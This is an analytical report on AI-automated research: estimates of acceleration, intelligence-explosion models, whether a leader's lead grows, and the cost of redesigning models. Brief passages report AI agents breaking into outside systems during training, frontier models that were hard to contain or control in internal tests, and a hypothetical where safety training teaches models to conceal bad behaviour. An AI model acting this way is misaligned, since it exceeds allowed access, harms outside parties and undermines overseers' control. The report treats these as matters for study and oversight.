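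METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust. The public estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other developers are included.

Another objection is that AI progress can speed up for reasons other than automation. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in several measures of capability that seemed to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, when AI still wrote very little of the leading companies' code. A single new method might also explain the latest acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with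 no lasting change of pace, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out.

OpenAI's data fit METR's conclusion less well. Grendel1209 (2026), an anonymous forum user, points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that experiments per OpenAI researcher nearly levelled off while agent use rose sharply. If AI assistance had doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should show signs of a speedup too, since the two companies' models are nearly equal. This doubt is reasonable, but compute limits how many experiments anyone can run, and better-chosen experiments could still speed up progress.

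*How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) finds a sharp acceleration in public discoveries of security vulnerabilities, but no dramatic acceleration in public discoveries of optimisations, which are probably closer to AI research. However, AI companies may be keeping their best optimisations to themselves.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the pace of progress at Anthropic really has doubled, AI must be multiplying the company's research labour by far more than two. Progress comes from better methods and more training compute, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase four to nine times, the square of the speed-up in methods. Ideas also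 get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate AI's effect on their own work at about twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure. Both estimates are rough, but they imply that multiplying research labour by ten has only about doubled the pace of progress, so something other than labour is already limiting it.

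### When progress feeds on itself

As long as humans do part of AI research, they limit how fast it can go. After full automation, the amount of research labour would depend on the AI and the compute available to run it. Whether progress then sped up or slowed down would depend on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in effectiveness each time cumulative research effort doubles.

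Forethought's paper illustrates the idea with a toy model. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs write them in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress slows down.

In general, doubling cumulative effort gives r doublings of software. One doubling of software therefore requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. But the AI staff also doubles each time, so it does this work in half the time. Each doubling of software takes

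2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before.

The table shows the effect over ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as effective. It assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues use as an estimate of the recent pace.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
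| 0.8 | 1.19 | 21 months | 111 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.6 months | 28 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 1 week | 15 months |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. It can't accelerate forever, because software would eventually approach physical limits and r would fall.

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, so all three imply acceleration. But the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the third lies entirely above 1. If r were 0.38, each doubling would take about three times as long as the one before.

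Chan and colleagues calculate from the averages of these estimates that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They use a more general formula, in which doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2^λ. The average λ is 1.40, so twice as many researchers would produce 2.6 times as much progress. That is hard to believe because, as the article itself points out, researchers who work in parallel often duplicate one another's efforts. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would still happen, in about 23 months instead of 17, but the conclusion would not hold if r were below 1.

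Estimates of r from past data could be too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people publishing in a field, which is a crude proxy. Compute was also growing quickly over the period they studied, so they may have credited researchers with gains that came from more chips. But most estimates of r leave out the large improvements made after the first stage of training. The estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can employ depends more directly on how efficiently it can run one.

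### What could slow the loop

The most serious obstacle is probably limited compute for experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would each get very little.

Forethought adjusts for this by multiplying r by the weight of labour, as opposed to compute, in producing results. With the equal weights in Cotra's example, Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9 would become 0.6 to 0.95, and progress would slow after full automation. But AI researchers interviewed by the forecasting project AI 2027 thought that working with a tenth of their compute would make them only 40% slower. That implies a weight of about 0.78 for labour, which gives a range of 0.93 to 1.48. So the case for an explosion depends heavily on how well researchers could work with less compute per person, which few of them have tried.

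Forethought suggests that better algorithms could get around the shortage by letting the same chips run more experiments. Chan and colleagues reply that the same algorithms also make frontier training runs more powerful. If an experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of a frontier run to be worth doing, better algorithms don't let researchers run more experiments. The limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion would be impossible in that case. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, but nobody knows how far this will work.

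Data may be less of a problem for AI research than for other fields. On current trends, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have got around this limit by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether the attempts succeed. Much of AI research also allows quick tests, but biology often doesn't, so AI that was improving rapidly at AI research might improve much more slowly at designing medicines.

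Tasks that are hard to automate could limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 80% of a research project instantly and people took as long as before over the remaining 20%, the project would go only five times as fast. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough overcomes such bottlenecks. They concede that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult.

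Training also takes time. A frontier run can last three months or more, but by the tenth doubling at r = 1.9, software would be doubling every week. A developer could not train a new model from scratch that quickly. It could keep improving an existing model or use more efficient methods to shorten the runs, but shorter runs would use up some of the gains that might otherwise go into better models.

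METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell how METR weighed them.

### A forecast of size and speed

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) combines r with other estimates to forecast what would happen after full automation. It assumes that a developer replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, and that compute stays fixed from then on.

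The results depend mainly on three uncertain numbers. The first is how many times as fast software progress immediately becomes, which ranges from 2 to 32 with a median of 8. The second is the starting value of r, which ranges from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. The third is how many times as efficient software can become before it reaches its limits, which ranges from a million to 10 million billion (10^16). As software approaches those limits, r falls steadily. A simulation draws values from these ranges many times and calculates the course of progress for each draw.

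In about 60% of the runs, at least three years of AI progress at recent rates fit into one year. In about 20%, at least ten years do. The chance of fitting three years into four months is about 40%. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT.

The 60% figure depends less on the feedback loop than it may appear to. Forethought assumes that software accounted for half of recent progress. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed there, software alone would produce four years of overall progress in the first year, even with r at exactly 1. Ten years of progress in one year is a much stronger claim, because it usually requires r to stay high and the limits to be far away.

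The usual criticism of the forecast is that its inputs are guesses, and Forethought largely agrees, warning of "garbage in, garbage out". One source for the initial speed-up is a survey of five researchers, whose estimates of how much overall progress would speed up ranged from 2 to 20 times. When the same people estimated each cause of the speed-up separately, their average answer was almost three times as high. How far software is from its limits is even harder to estimate. The simulation can show what follows from these guesses, but running it thousands of times doesn't make them more accurate. The forecast is best read as a reason to take a threefold or even tenfold acceleration seriously, without much confidence in the percentages.

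If every developer sped up threefold, the median time a model spends at the top of the ECI would fall from seven weeks to a little over two. Some developers may speed up more than others, which would affect the leader's margin. Faster research could also make older systems easier to redesign.

Forethought's scenario also leaves out deliberate pauses. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks after its agents had broken into outside systems. When it restricted experiments with Astra-class models in August, greater use of other models offset about 85% of the drop in computing within a week. A company can therefore slow work on its most capable models while much of its other research continues.

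## Whether automated research widens the leader's lead

Once AI does most of the research, the developer with the best model will also have the best automated researchers, so its lead in capability would probably grow. But rivals wouldn't necessarily take longer to match each advance, because that depends on how much of the leader's progress stays inside the company. A lead of a few weeks therefore might not become permanent, though many people conclude that it would.

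### The claim that any lead is enough

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes, without endorsing, a "dominance doctrine" in which automated research widens the leader's lead. On this view, shortages of chips or energy may still slow progress once AI does the research, but AI can help there too, for instance by designing faster chips. Each developer's pace then depends only on how good its AI is at research, so any gap can only grow, and even a small initial lead becomes insurmountable.

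They quote several supporters, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who thinks a lead of months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. They also quote a pitch deck in which Anthropic forecast that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. In late October 2026, the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within three ECI points of one another, so none had pulled away from the other two. The forecast has held up better for companies outside this group, because no fourth company has taken the lead.

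The last step in the argument is the weak one. A growing gap in capability isn't necessarily insurmountable, because the follower's AI also improves and speeds up the follower's research.

### Two cars on a ramp

In 2019, Kokotajlo defended a more careful version with a model in which many projects make discoveries and choose whether to publish them. Each project can use all public discoveries plus its own secret ones. Suppose the world publishes 1,000 discoveries a year, the leading project keeps 20 secret and the runner-up keeps 15. The leader's secrets are about 2% of all discoveries, yet its lead over the runner-up grows by five discoveries a year. A leader can therefore pull away from each rival without outpacing the rest of the world combined.

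Kokotajlo then argued that the leader could keep a lead of months or even years while progress everywhere became 10 to 100 times as fast. The *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdraws this argument because the argument confused leads in ideas with leads in clock time. Apparently no commenters on the original post had noticed the mistake.

If every project keeps everything secret and follows the same growth path, the leader's lead grows in ideas but not in time. For example, suppose each project's stock of ideas doubles every year and the leader is a year ahead. When the leader has 200 ideas, the follower has 100. A year later, the leader has 400 and the follower has 200, so the lead has doubled to 200 ideas but is still one year.

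This holds for any value of r, the returns to research effort, because a follower with the same resources speeds up or slows down at the same stages as the leader did.

Real projects share many ideas, and in Kokotajlo's second case 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public work. Suppose the leader is 100 ideas ahead when each project gains 100 a year, so its lead is one year. Then progress becomes ten times as fast. Each year both projects gain 900 public ideas, while the leader adds 100 of its own and the follower adds 80. After a year the leader is 120 ideas ahead, but the follower now gains 980 ideas a year and could gain those 120 in about six weeks. Because the gap grows by only 20 ideas a year, the leader would need more than 40 years to restore its one-year lead.

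Better chips have a similar effect to public ideas, because they reach all buyers at about the same time. So even perfect secrecy wouldn't make AI development quite like the ramp.

### What a three-month lead is worth

A simple approximation links the two measures of a lead:

capability gap ≈ rate of progress × clock-time lead.

The best models have gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a three-month lead is 3.5 points, slightly more than the gain from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro. If progress were ten times as fast, the same three-month lead would be 35 points, about the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which took developers more than three years to achieve.

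Open-weight models provide a rough check on the formula. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 they have trailed closed models by an average of four months and 8 points. At 14 points a year, a four-month lag should produce a gap of only 4.7 points. Most of the discrepancy arises because Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up once its score was no longer significantly worse. If the scores had to match, Epoch AI says, the average lag would be six months, which should produce a gap of 7 points.

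The formula uses the leader's average rate over the period that separates it from the follower, so the gap widens gradually. A three-month lead would equal about 14 points one month after a sudden tenfold acceleration, and 35 points after three months.

A 35-point gap would matter a great deal to anyone competing with the leader's model or defending against it, but it may matter less for how often the leading developer changes. A company that releases a model every seven weeks gains about 2 points per release at today's pace, and would gain about 19 at ten times the pace. In both cases, a follower three months behind is about two releases behind, so it needs luck or insight worth three months of work to overtake the leader. However, a discovery worth a fixed number of points would help the follower less at the faster pace. OpenAI's o1-mini beat the previous leader by 6.6 points, which would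 be enough to close a 3.5-point gap but not a 35-point one.

### What would make the lead longer

If the leader gets through the same stages faster than the follower does, its lead in clock time grows. If the leader is k times as fast, the lead grows by k − 1 months every month.

More compute is one way to speed up research. Parrack estimates that a developer with 3.5 times a rival's compute does research about 1.9 times as fast, which would add nearly 11 months to its lead in a year. The gap between the leading companies is smaller, with OpenAI having about 1.5 times Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. If research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, as in Parrack's estimate, OpenAI would be about 1.2 times as fast and would gain two or three months a year. Yet by October 2026 the two companies' best models had the same ECI score, so other factors can outweigh a compute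 advantage of this size.

A tenfold disadvantage is much harder to overcome. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways a developer might do so. Each works only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one.

The first way for a follower to make up for having less compute is to have better ideas. But companies with plenty of compute, mainly OpenAI and Google, produced many of the most notable innovations, and some of these, including the transformer, save more compute the larger the model. The second way is to copy. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But the leader can copy too, and a follower that learns a new method still needs months to train a model with it. The third way is distillation, which Epoch AI thinks could make up for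 a several-fold difference in compute, but probably not a tenfold one.

### Models that stay inside the company

If a developer keeps its best model to itself, rivals can't distill it, and for a while they can't use it for their research either. Long delays before release have happened before. Buck points out in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that OpenAI finished the first stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept the work behind o1 secret for about ten months.

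Buck thinks competition has since forced companies to release models sooner. The post estimates that joining a leading AI company is about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This is a guess about knowledge that helps with AI safety, but it gives some idea of how long secrets last. Buck expects the trend toward earlier releases to reverse if one company's AI speeds up its research enough to give it a solid lead, because the company would then feel less pressure to release anything.

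GPT-6 Astra shows what a company might gain from even a short delay before releasing a model. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Two days later Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex, wrote on X that Astra had probably been OpenAI's biggest competitive advantage before its release. He added that OpenAI had moved some of its plans forward by six months because productivity had jumped so much (post reproduced in Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). OpenAI was running experiments with Astra-class models by 20 July, so its staff may have had some version for six weeks or more before the release.

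Gaining six months within weeks would be extraordinary, but Sottiaux was describing planned releases, which may not reflect the pace of research, and he had an obvious interest in promoting Astra. OpenAI's own report on research acceleration is more cautious and says overall progress probably won't keep up with its figures for code, experiments and agent use.

On 8 September, five days after the release, OpenAI announced a mathematical result from a model it called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". So even a rival that bought access to Astra on the first day was behind what OpenAI had in house. Liberty thinks the key question is whether this kind of lead grows faster than the capabilities behind it spread to rivals. If each private model helps to build the next before rivals have matched it, releasing models won't close the gap.

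The gap between private and public models may now be quite large. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. One known example is the research version of Claude behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The sources also said that the most advanced models were so hard to contain or control in internal tests that people at the companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, or even whether to train new ones. The closeness of the public models in October is therefore weak evidence about which company was ahead in private.

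Rivals lose access to a model whether a company holds it back for safety or for commercial reasons. But a company that does so for safety may gain less than it appears, because a model that staff can't control is also dangerous to use for research. Developers could end up least free to use their most capable models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. In August, early evidence that Astra might be exceptionally good at hacking led OpenAI to restrict training experiments with it, and the number of chips assigned to them fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability.

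In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, four expected public release, and six had more mixed views, for example that companies would differ.

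The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. Ten researchers mentioned limited compute, since chips that serve customers aren't available for research. One thought that $100,000 of compute might produce as much research as $1 million in researchers' salaries. Ten mentioned the need for money as a reason to expect releases instead. A startup founder argued that developers have to raise another $20 billion every year and can't do so without showing investors growing revenue.

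So far, the need for money has led companies to release Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, though after a delay. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to compromise by keeping a large model for themselves and selling smaller models distilled from it. That would give customers a good product without letting rivals use the leader's best model for their own AI research.

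Releasing the best model wouldn't put everyone on equal terms either. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) counts a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work such as AI research, even if the public can also use it. A developer can run far more copies of its own model than it sells to any one rival, and can give those copies its own code and unpublished results. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that models serving outside customers have only limited access to sensitive data and infrastructure.

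### Building on the leader's model

A follower may not have to repeat all the leader's steps. Suppose a developer uses one model to build a second, uses the second to build a third, and then sells access to the third. A follower can use the third model to build a fourth without having paid to develop the first three. Distillation mostly helps a follower catch up, but a follower that uses the leader's model to do new research might even get ahead.

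Meta reportedly spends billions of dollars a year on Claude, according to Liberty. If followers could buy access to the leader's best automated researcher on equal terms, automation would make catching up easier than it is now, when a company has to hire people away from its rivals one at a time.

A follower that rents the leader's model is still at a disadvantage. If the leader uses a model privately for six weeks before selling it, the follower's tools are about 1.6 ECI points behind at today's pace, and would be about 16 points behind at ten times that pace. The follower also needs its own chips for experiments and training, because a rented model replaces research staff but not compute. Its fees also help the leader buy more compute.

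The leader can also limit what it sells. A contract that forbids customers from developing competing models would be hard to enforce, since AI research looks much like other programming. Capping each customer's usage would be easier, because large-scale research takes a lot of compute. The leader could instead sell only weaker models, narrow models or finished products.

These limits work better when there are fewer sellers. When three developers are close together, a follower needs only one of them to sell, and each has a reason to do so before the others. If one developer were far ahead, it could refuse to sell, and the follower would have to use an older model or an open-weight one. So buying the leader's model is a good way to catch up while the lead is small, but it may stop working once the lead is large.

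### Leaks and theft

Some discoveries get out without the leader's consent. Britain's laws failed to keep its early industrial technology at home because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and know-how. Kokotajlo thinks a company can keep secrets better than a whole economy can, and would need to keep them for only months or a few years. Even successful spying may not help quickly. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but built its first bomb four years after the United States.

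Kokotajlo's argument relies on leaks not speeding up along with research. Suppose a follower steals the leader's best model every six months. On average, its newest stolen copy is three months out of date. That puts it 3.5 points behind at today's pace but 35 points behind at ten times the pace, even though it steals just as often. AI could also make spying easier or make it easier to prevent, and Kokotajlo isn't confident which effect would be larger.

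A stolen model would immediately give the follower the results of years of private work, including techniques it had never worked out. The follower would still need enough chips to run many copies, so theft would help a state or a large company much more than a small one.

Leaks already seem to be common. Buck hears a lot about one AI company by talking to friends at another. Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against its training data, before Google DeepMind published them. Buck has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies knew about the training method behind o1, so secrets may sometimes last longer than their owners think. Buck expects that this gossip might stop during an intelligence explosion.

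A reader of Kokotajlo's review suggested that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which won't speed up as much as technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but wasn't sure it would offset the shrinking of clock-time leads when everyone speeds up.

### How much progress stays in-house

The disagreement is about how much of its progress the leader makes itself and manages to keep. The *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggests that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a several-year acceleration would probably gain a decisive advantage.

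An invented example shows why the share of progress that comes from private work matters. The leader starts three months, or 3.5 points, ahead. Progress then becomes ten times as fast, so the leader gains 140 points a year. Some of that gain comes from the leader's private work, and the follower gets the rest at the same time. The follower's own private work adds half as much as the leader's, because the follower has a worse model and less compute. The table shows where the two stand after one year.

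| Share of the leader's progress that stays private | Capability lead | Clock-time lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5 points | 9 days |
| 10% | 10.5 points | 4 weeks |
| 30% | 24.5 points | 2.5 months |
| 50% | 38.5 points | 4.4 months |
| 90% | 66.5 points | 10 months |

The capability lead grows if any progress stays private. The clock-time lead shrinks in the first year unless more than about 36% of progress stays private. But private gains add up, so if 30% stays private, the clock-time lead would be back above three months by the end of the second year, at about 4.6 months.

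Nobody has measured this share for automated research. The closest evidence is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which compares 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses a regression to separate four influences on a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark: training compute, progress shared by the whole field, techniques specific to the developer, and anything peculiar to the model.

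Developer-specific techniques explained 14–18% of the differences in performance. Among the best models, though, training compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. Shared progress made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period, while the compute used to train the top-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold. The 5,000-fold figure probably overstates the role of compute, because the comparison starts with Meta's Llama 2 70B even though GPT-4 was already available and much better.

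The results of Mertens and colleagues suggest that secret techniques matter little at the frontier, which could help followers that have enough compute. A rival can read a paper for free but has to pay for its own chips. If compute drives most progress, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google should be able to stay within months of one another, because all three can get it on a similar scale. A developer with a tenth as much compute would fall further behind even if it knew all their secret techniques.

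The data end in March 2025, when people still did nearly all the research. Automation could raise the private share, because discoveries now spread partly through researchers changing jobs and talking to friends at other companies. Automated researchers would do neither unless their owner allowed it, so more of what they found would stay in the company until somebody published, leaked or stole it.

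## Whether automated research makes earlier choices cheaper to replace

Automated research may help a leader extend its lead, but it could also help developers undo old decisions. If AI does research and engineering cheaply, a developer can abandon an architecture, training method or safety method that would once have been too expensive to replace. The saving is probably real, though much smaller than the speed-up in research alone, and it matters only if someone wants to make the change.

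### The stages of a redesign

Suppose a developer discovers that its safety training teaches models to conceal bad behaviour rather than avoid it. Its researchers first have to find an alternative method and test it on small models, where a failed attempt uses little compute. If it works, they retrain a full-size model and check whether that model is safe. Customers and staff then have to switch to the new model, along with the software they have adjusted to the old one's behaviour.

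A new safety method may require repeating only the later part of training, but a new architecture usually requires training from scratch, because weights trained for one architecture rarely work in another.

AI already speeds up the small-scale tests, but it is less clear how much it helps find the alternative. In Epoch AI's test of independent discovery, no model found a training technique as good as the one people had recently published. Limited compute for experiments also slows both finding and testing the alternative. Retraining depends mostly on chips, safety checks depend partly on human judgement, and switching to the new model depends on people outside the company.

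An invented example shows how much this matters. A redesign takes twelve months today: five for research (the search and the small-scale tests), three for training, two for safety testing and two for migration. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the total becomes

0.5 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 7.5 months.

If a redesign takes twelve months, five of them research, making the research ten times as fast cuts the total to seven and a half months, which is only 1.6 times as fast as before. Even instant research would leave seven months of other work. To finish in about a month, the developer would have to speed up every stage tenfold. A redesign that was mostly research would gain more. With nine months of research and three of other work, the same tenfold speed-up in research would cut twelve months to just under four.

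Automated research would also make a developer more likely to pick a good method, a benefit the total doesn't include. The developer could investigate ten alternatives in the time one used to take, and retrain with only the most promising. Putting the new method into use would still take months.

### Moving users and software

Faster research leaves seven months untouched, of which the two for migration look easiest to shorten. By the autumn of 2026, AI was rebuilding software that people had found too laborious to rebuild. In *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, Koebler (2026) describes the end of decomp.dev, a website for hobbyists who decompile video games (recreate their source code from the finished program). The site's administrator wrote that even a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years. Koebler says recent models have made the work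 trivially easy, while the administrator said only that AI speeds up the work significantly if people guide it and review the code.

*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes one such project first-hand. Over three months, with help from other hobbyists, Heumann used AI agents to rebuild a popular first-person shooter, aiming for an accurate, stable and complete copy. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009) and reports that 83% of its functions now match the original byte for byte. 500 billion tokens is a lot for a hobbyist, but OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion a day, so it could produce that many in a little over an hour.

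TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* credits this success partly to the agent's ability to compare each rebuilt function with the original and try again if they differ. It also mentions old bank mainframe software, which is closer to the problem of migration. Organisations often keep an outdated system because nobody remembers exactly what it does, and AI that can reconstruct the code removes much of that difficulty.

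A project by Theorem, a company that uses AI to verify software, comes closer still, because it translated existing work into a new system and proved the translations correct. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes how AI translated 1,276 statements from a logic textbook into another formal language. The models did 97% of them unaided. People spent about two days solving six extremely difficult ones, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that doing everything by hand would have taken three person-months of translation and two and a half person-years of verification.

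Moving to a redesigned AI model is harder in one respect than rebuilding a game, which should behave exactly like the original. The new model should behave differently, at least where the old one was at fault, so its developer can use the old model's answers to check ordinary work but not the behaviour it wants to change. Customers such as hospitals and banks may also want to run their own trials before they switch, and automating the developer's research won't necessarily make those trials faster.

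### Checking safety

AI has also greatly reduced the work needed to prove that some software is free of certain faults. Formal verification means writing a mathematical proof that a program has a given property and having a computer check every step. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that this used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most projects. Anthropic and Theorem had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and in the process Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Tom Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

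Kleppmann forecast this kind of fall in cost in *Prediction* (December 2025). Language models make mistakes, but a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so the model only has to try again.

The guarantees are narrow, however. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 entry points that testers use to feed data into the libraries. The proofs establish that, for inputs under 64 MB, the program will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. They also assume a simplified model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. RISC-V processors are much less widely used than x86 ones, and easier to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports that two security companies combined frontier models with expert guidance to produce a proof covering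 the whole behaviour of one x86 program.

This progress should help developers replace the software around their models, such as the code that limits which files an agent can open. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) mentions a small example from Anthropic. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the code of a toolkit for building agents, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts.

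Formal verification helps much less with checking the model. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, the precise statement of what it should do, and nobody has a precise statement of what it means for a general-purpose model to behave safely. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, say that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions. Keles (2026) is very optimistic about the technique in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, but points out that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

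For the model itself, developers have to rely on experiments and people's judgement of the results. AI can run more experiments, but Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee. Safety testing might therefore take longer than the two months in the example.

### Shortening the training run

If a better method halves the compute needed to reach a given standard, a developer can train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time.

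Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this trade-off to estimate how much retraining would slow an intelligence explosion. Its central guess is that once AI does all the research, software has to double in effectiveness about five times before progress becomes twice as fast. Training also has to take half as long for the whole cycle to speed up, so the developer uses a sixth doubling to shorten it. The acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer. Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. For example, if one doubling were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

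A simple spreadsheet model in the same research note gives a much longer delay. In one version, the explosion takes 8 months without retraining. With retraining, it takes 27 months if the first fully automated researchers took 100 days to train, and 16 months if they took 30 days. The 20% estimate is for the case where developers shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up, whereas in the spreadsheet automation arrives while runs are still long. The note is explicitly rough, but the comparison shows that the delay depends heavily on whether developers have already moved to shorter runs when automation arrives.

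Forethought later added the sixth doubling to its main simulation and found almost no effect. The chance of fitting at least three years of progress into one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without, and the chance of fitting in ten years was 19% with retraining and 17% without, differences so small that they are probably noise.

These results are less reassuring for someone who wants to replace an architecture. The spreadsheet assumes that a developer can keep training the same model as algorithms improve, which is rarely possible after a change of architecture. The simulation also assumes that nobody pauses to let people understand new developments, check safety or assess legal risks, but people would need those pauses to oversee a redesign.

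Still, shorter training would help. The table applies a series of speed-ups to the example, with all figures in months.

| Stage | Today | Research ten times as fast | Migration ten times as fast too | Training four times as fast as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Training | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Safety testing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Migration | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 12 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 3.45 |

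Cutting training to a quarter would use up roughly a year's improvement in methods at the historical rate. In the last column, safety testing takes up more than half of the total, so a company in a hurry would have little else left to cut.

### Why a cheap redesign may not happen

Faster research lets a developer replace an old choice, but the developer still needs a reason to do so. In formal verification, that reason already existed because people wanted secure software, and Keles notes that growing cybersecurity risks have made proofs more valuable. Developers therefore started using proofs widely within about a year of AI making them affordable. Other changes could come just as quickly where cost is the only obstacle.

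Competition often discourages a redesign. At today's pace, rivals gain about 14 ECI points during a twelve-month redesign. If AI cut the redesign to 7.5 months but also doubled the overall pace of progress, rivals would gain 17.5 points in that time, so the developer would have more catching up to do. It could keep improving its old model during the redesign, but it would have to divide its compute between the two.

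Competition can favor a large change of method. Reasoning models were one such change, and other companies adopted them because they scored better. A method that makes a model safer but no more capable lacks that advantage. The developer could lose customers during the switch and gain little unless buyers or regulators can tell that the model is safer.

Easier rebuilding didn't always lead to careful work in video games either. The administrator of decomp.dev complained that while members were patiently decompiling a game, opportunists would rush out a version that barely worked. Others had AI complete unfinished human projects without contributing anything to the originals.

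Owners can also block a replacement that is technically easy. Heumann took down two earlier posts about the shooter and avoided naming it in the third, blaming "corporate America". AI developers' contracts and legal obligations can likewise keep an old system in use after the engineering obstacles to replacing it are gone.

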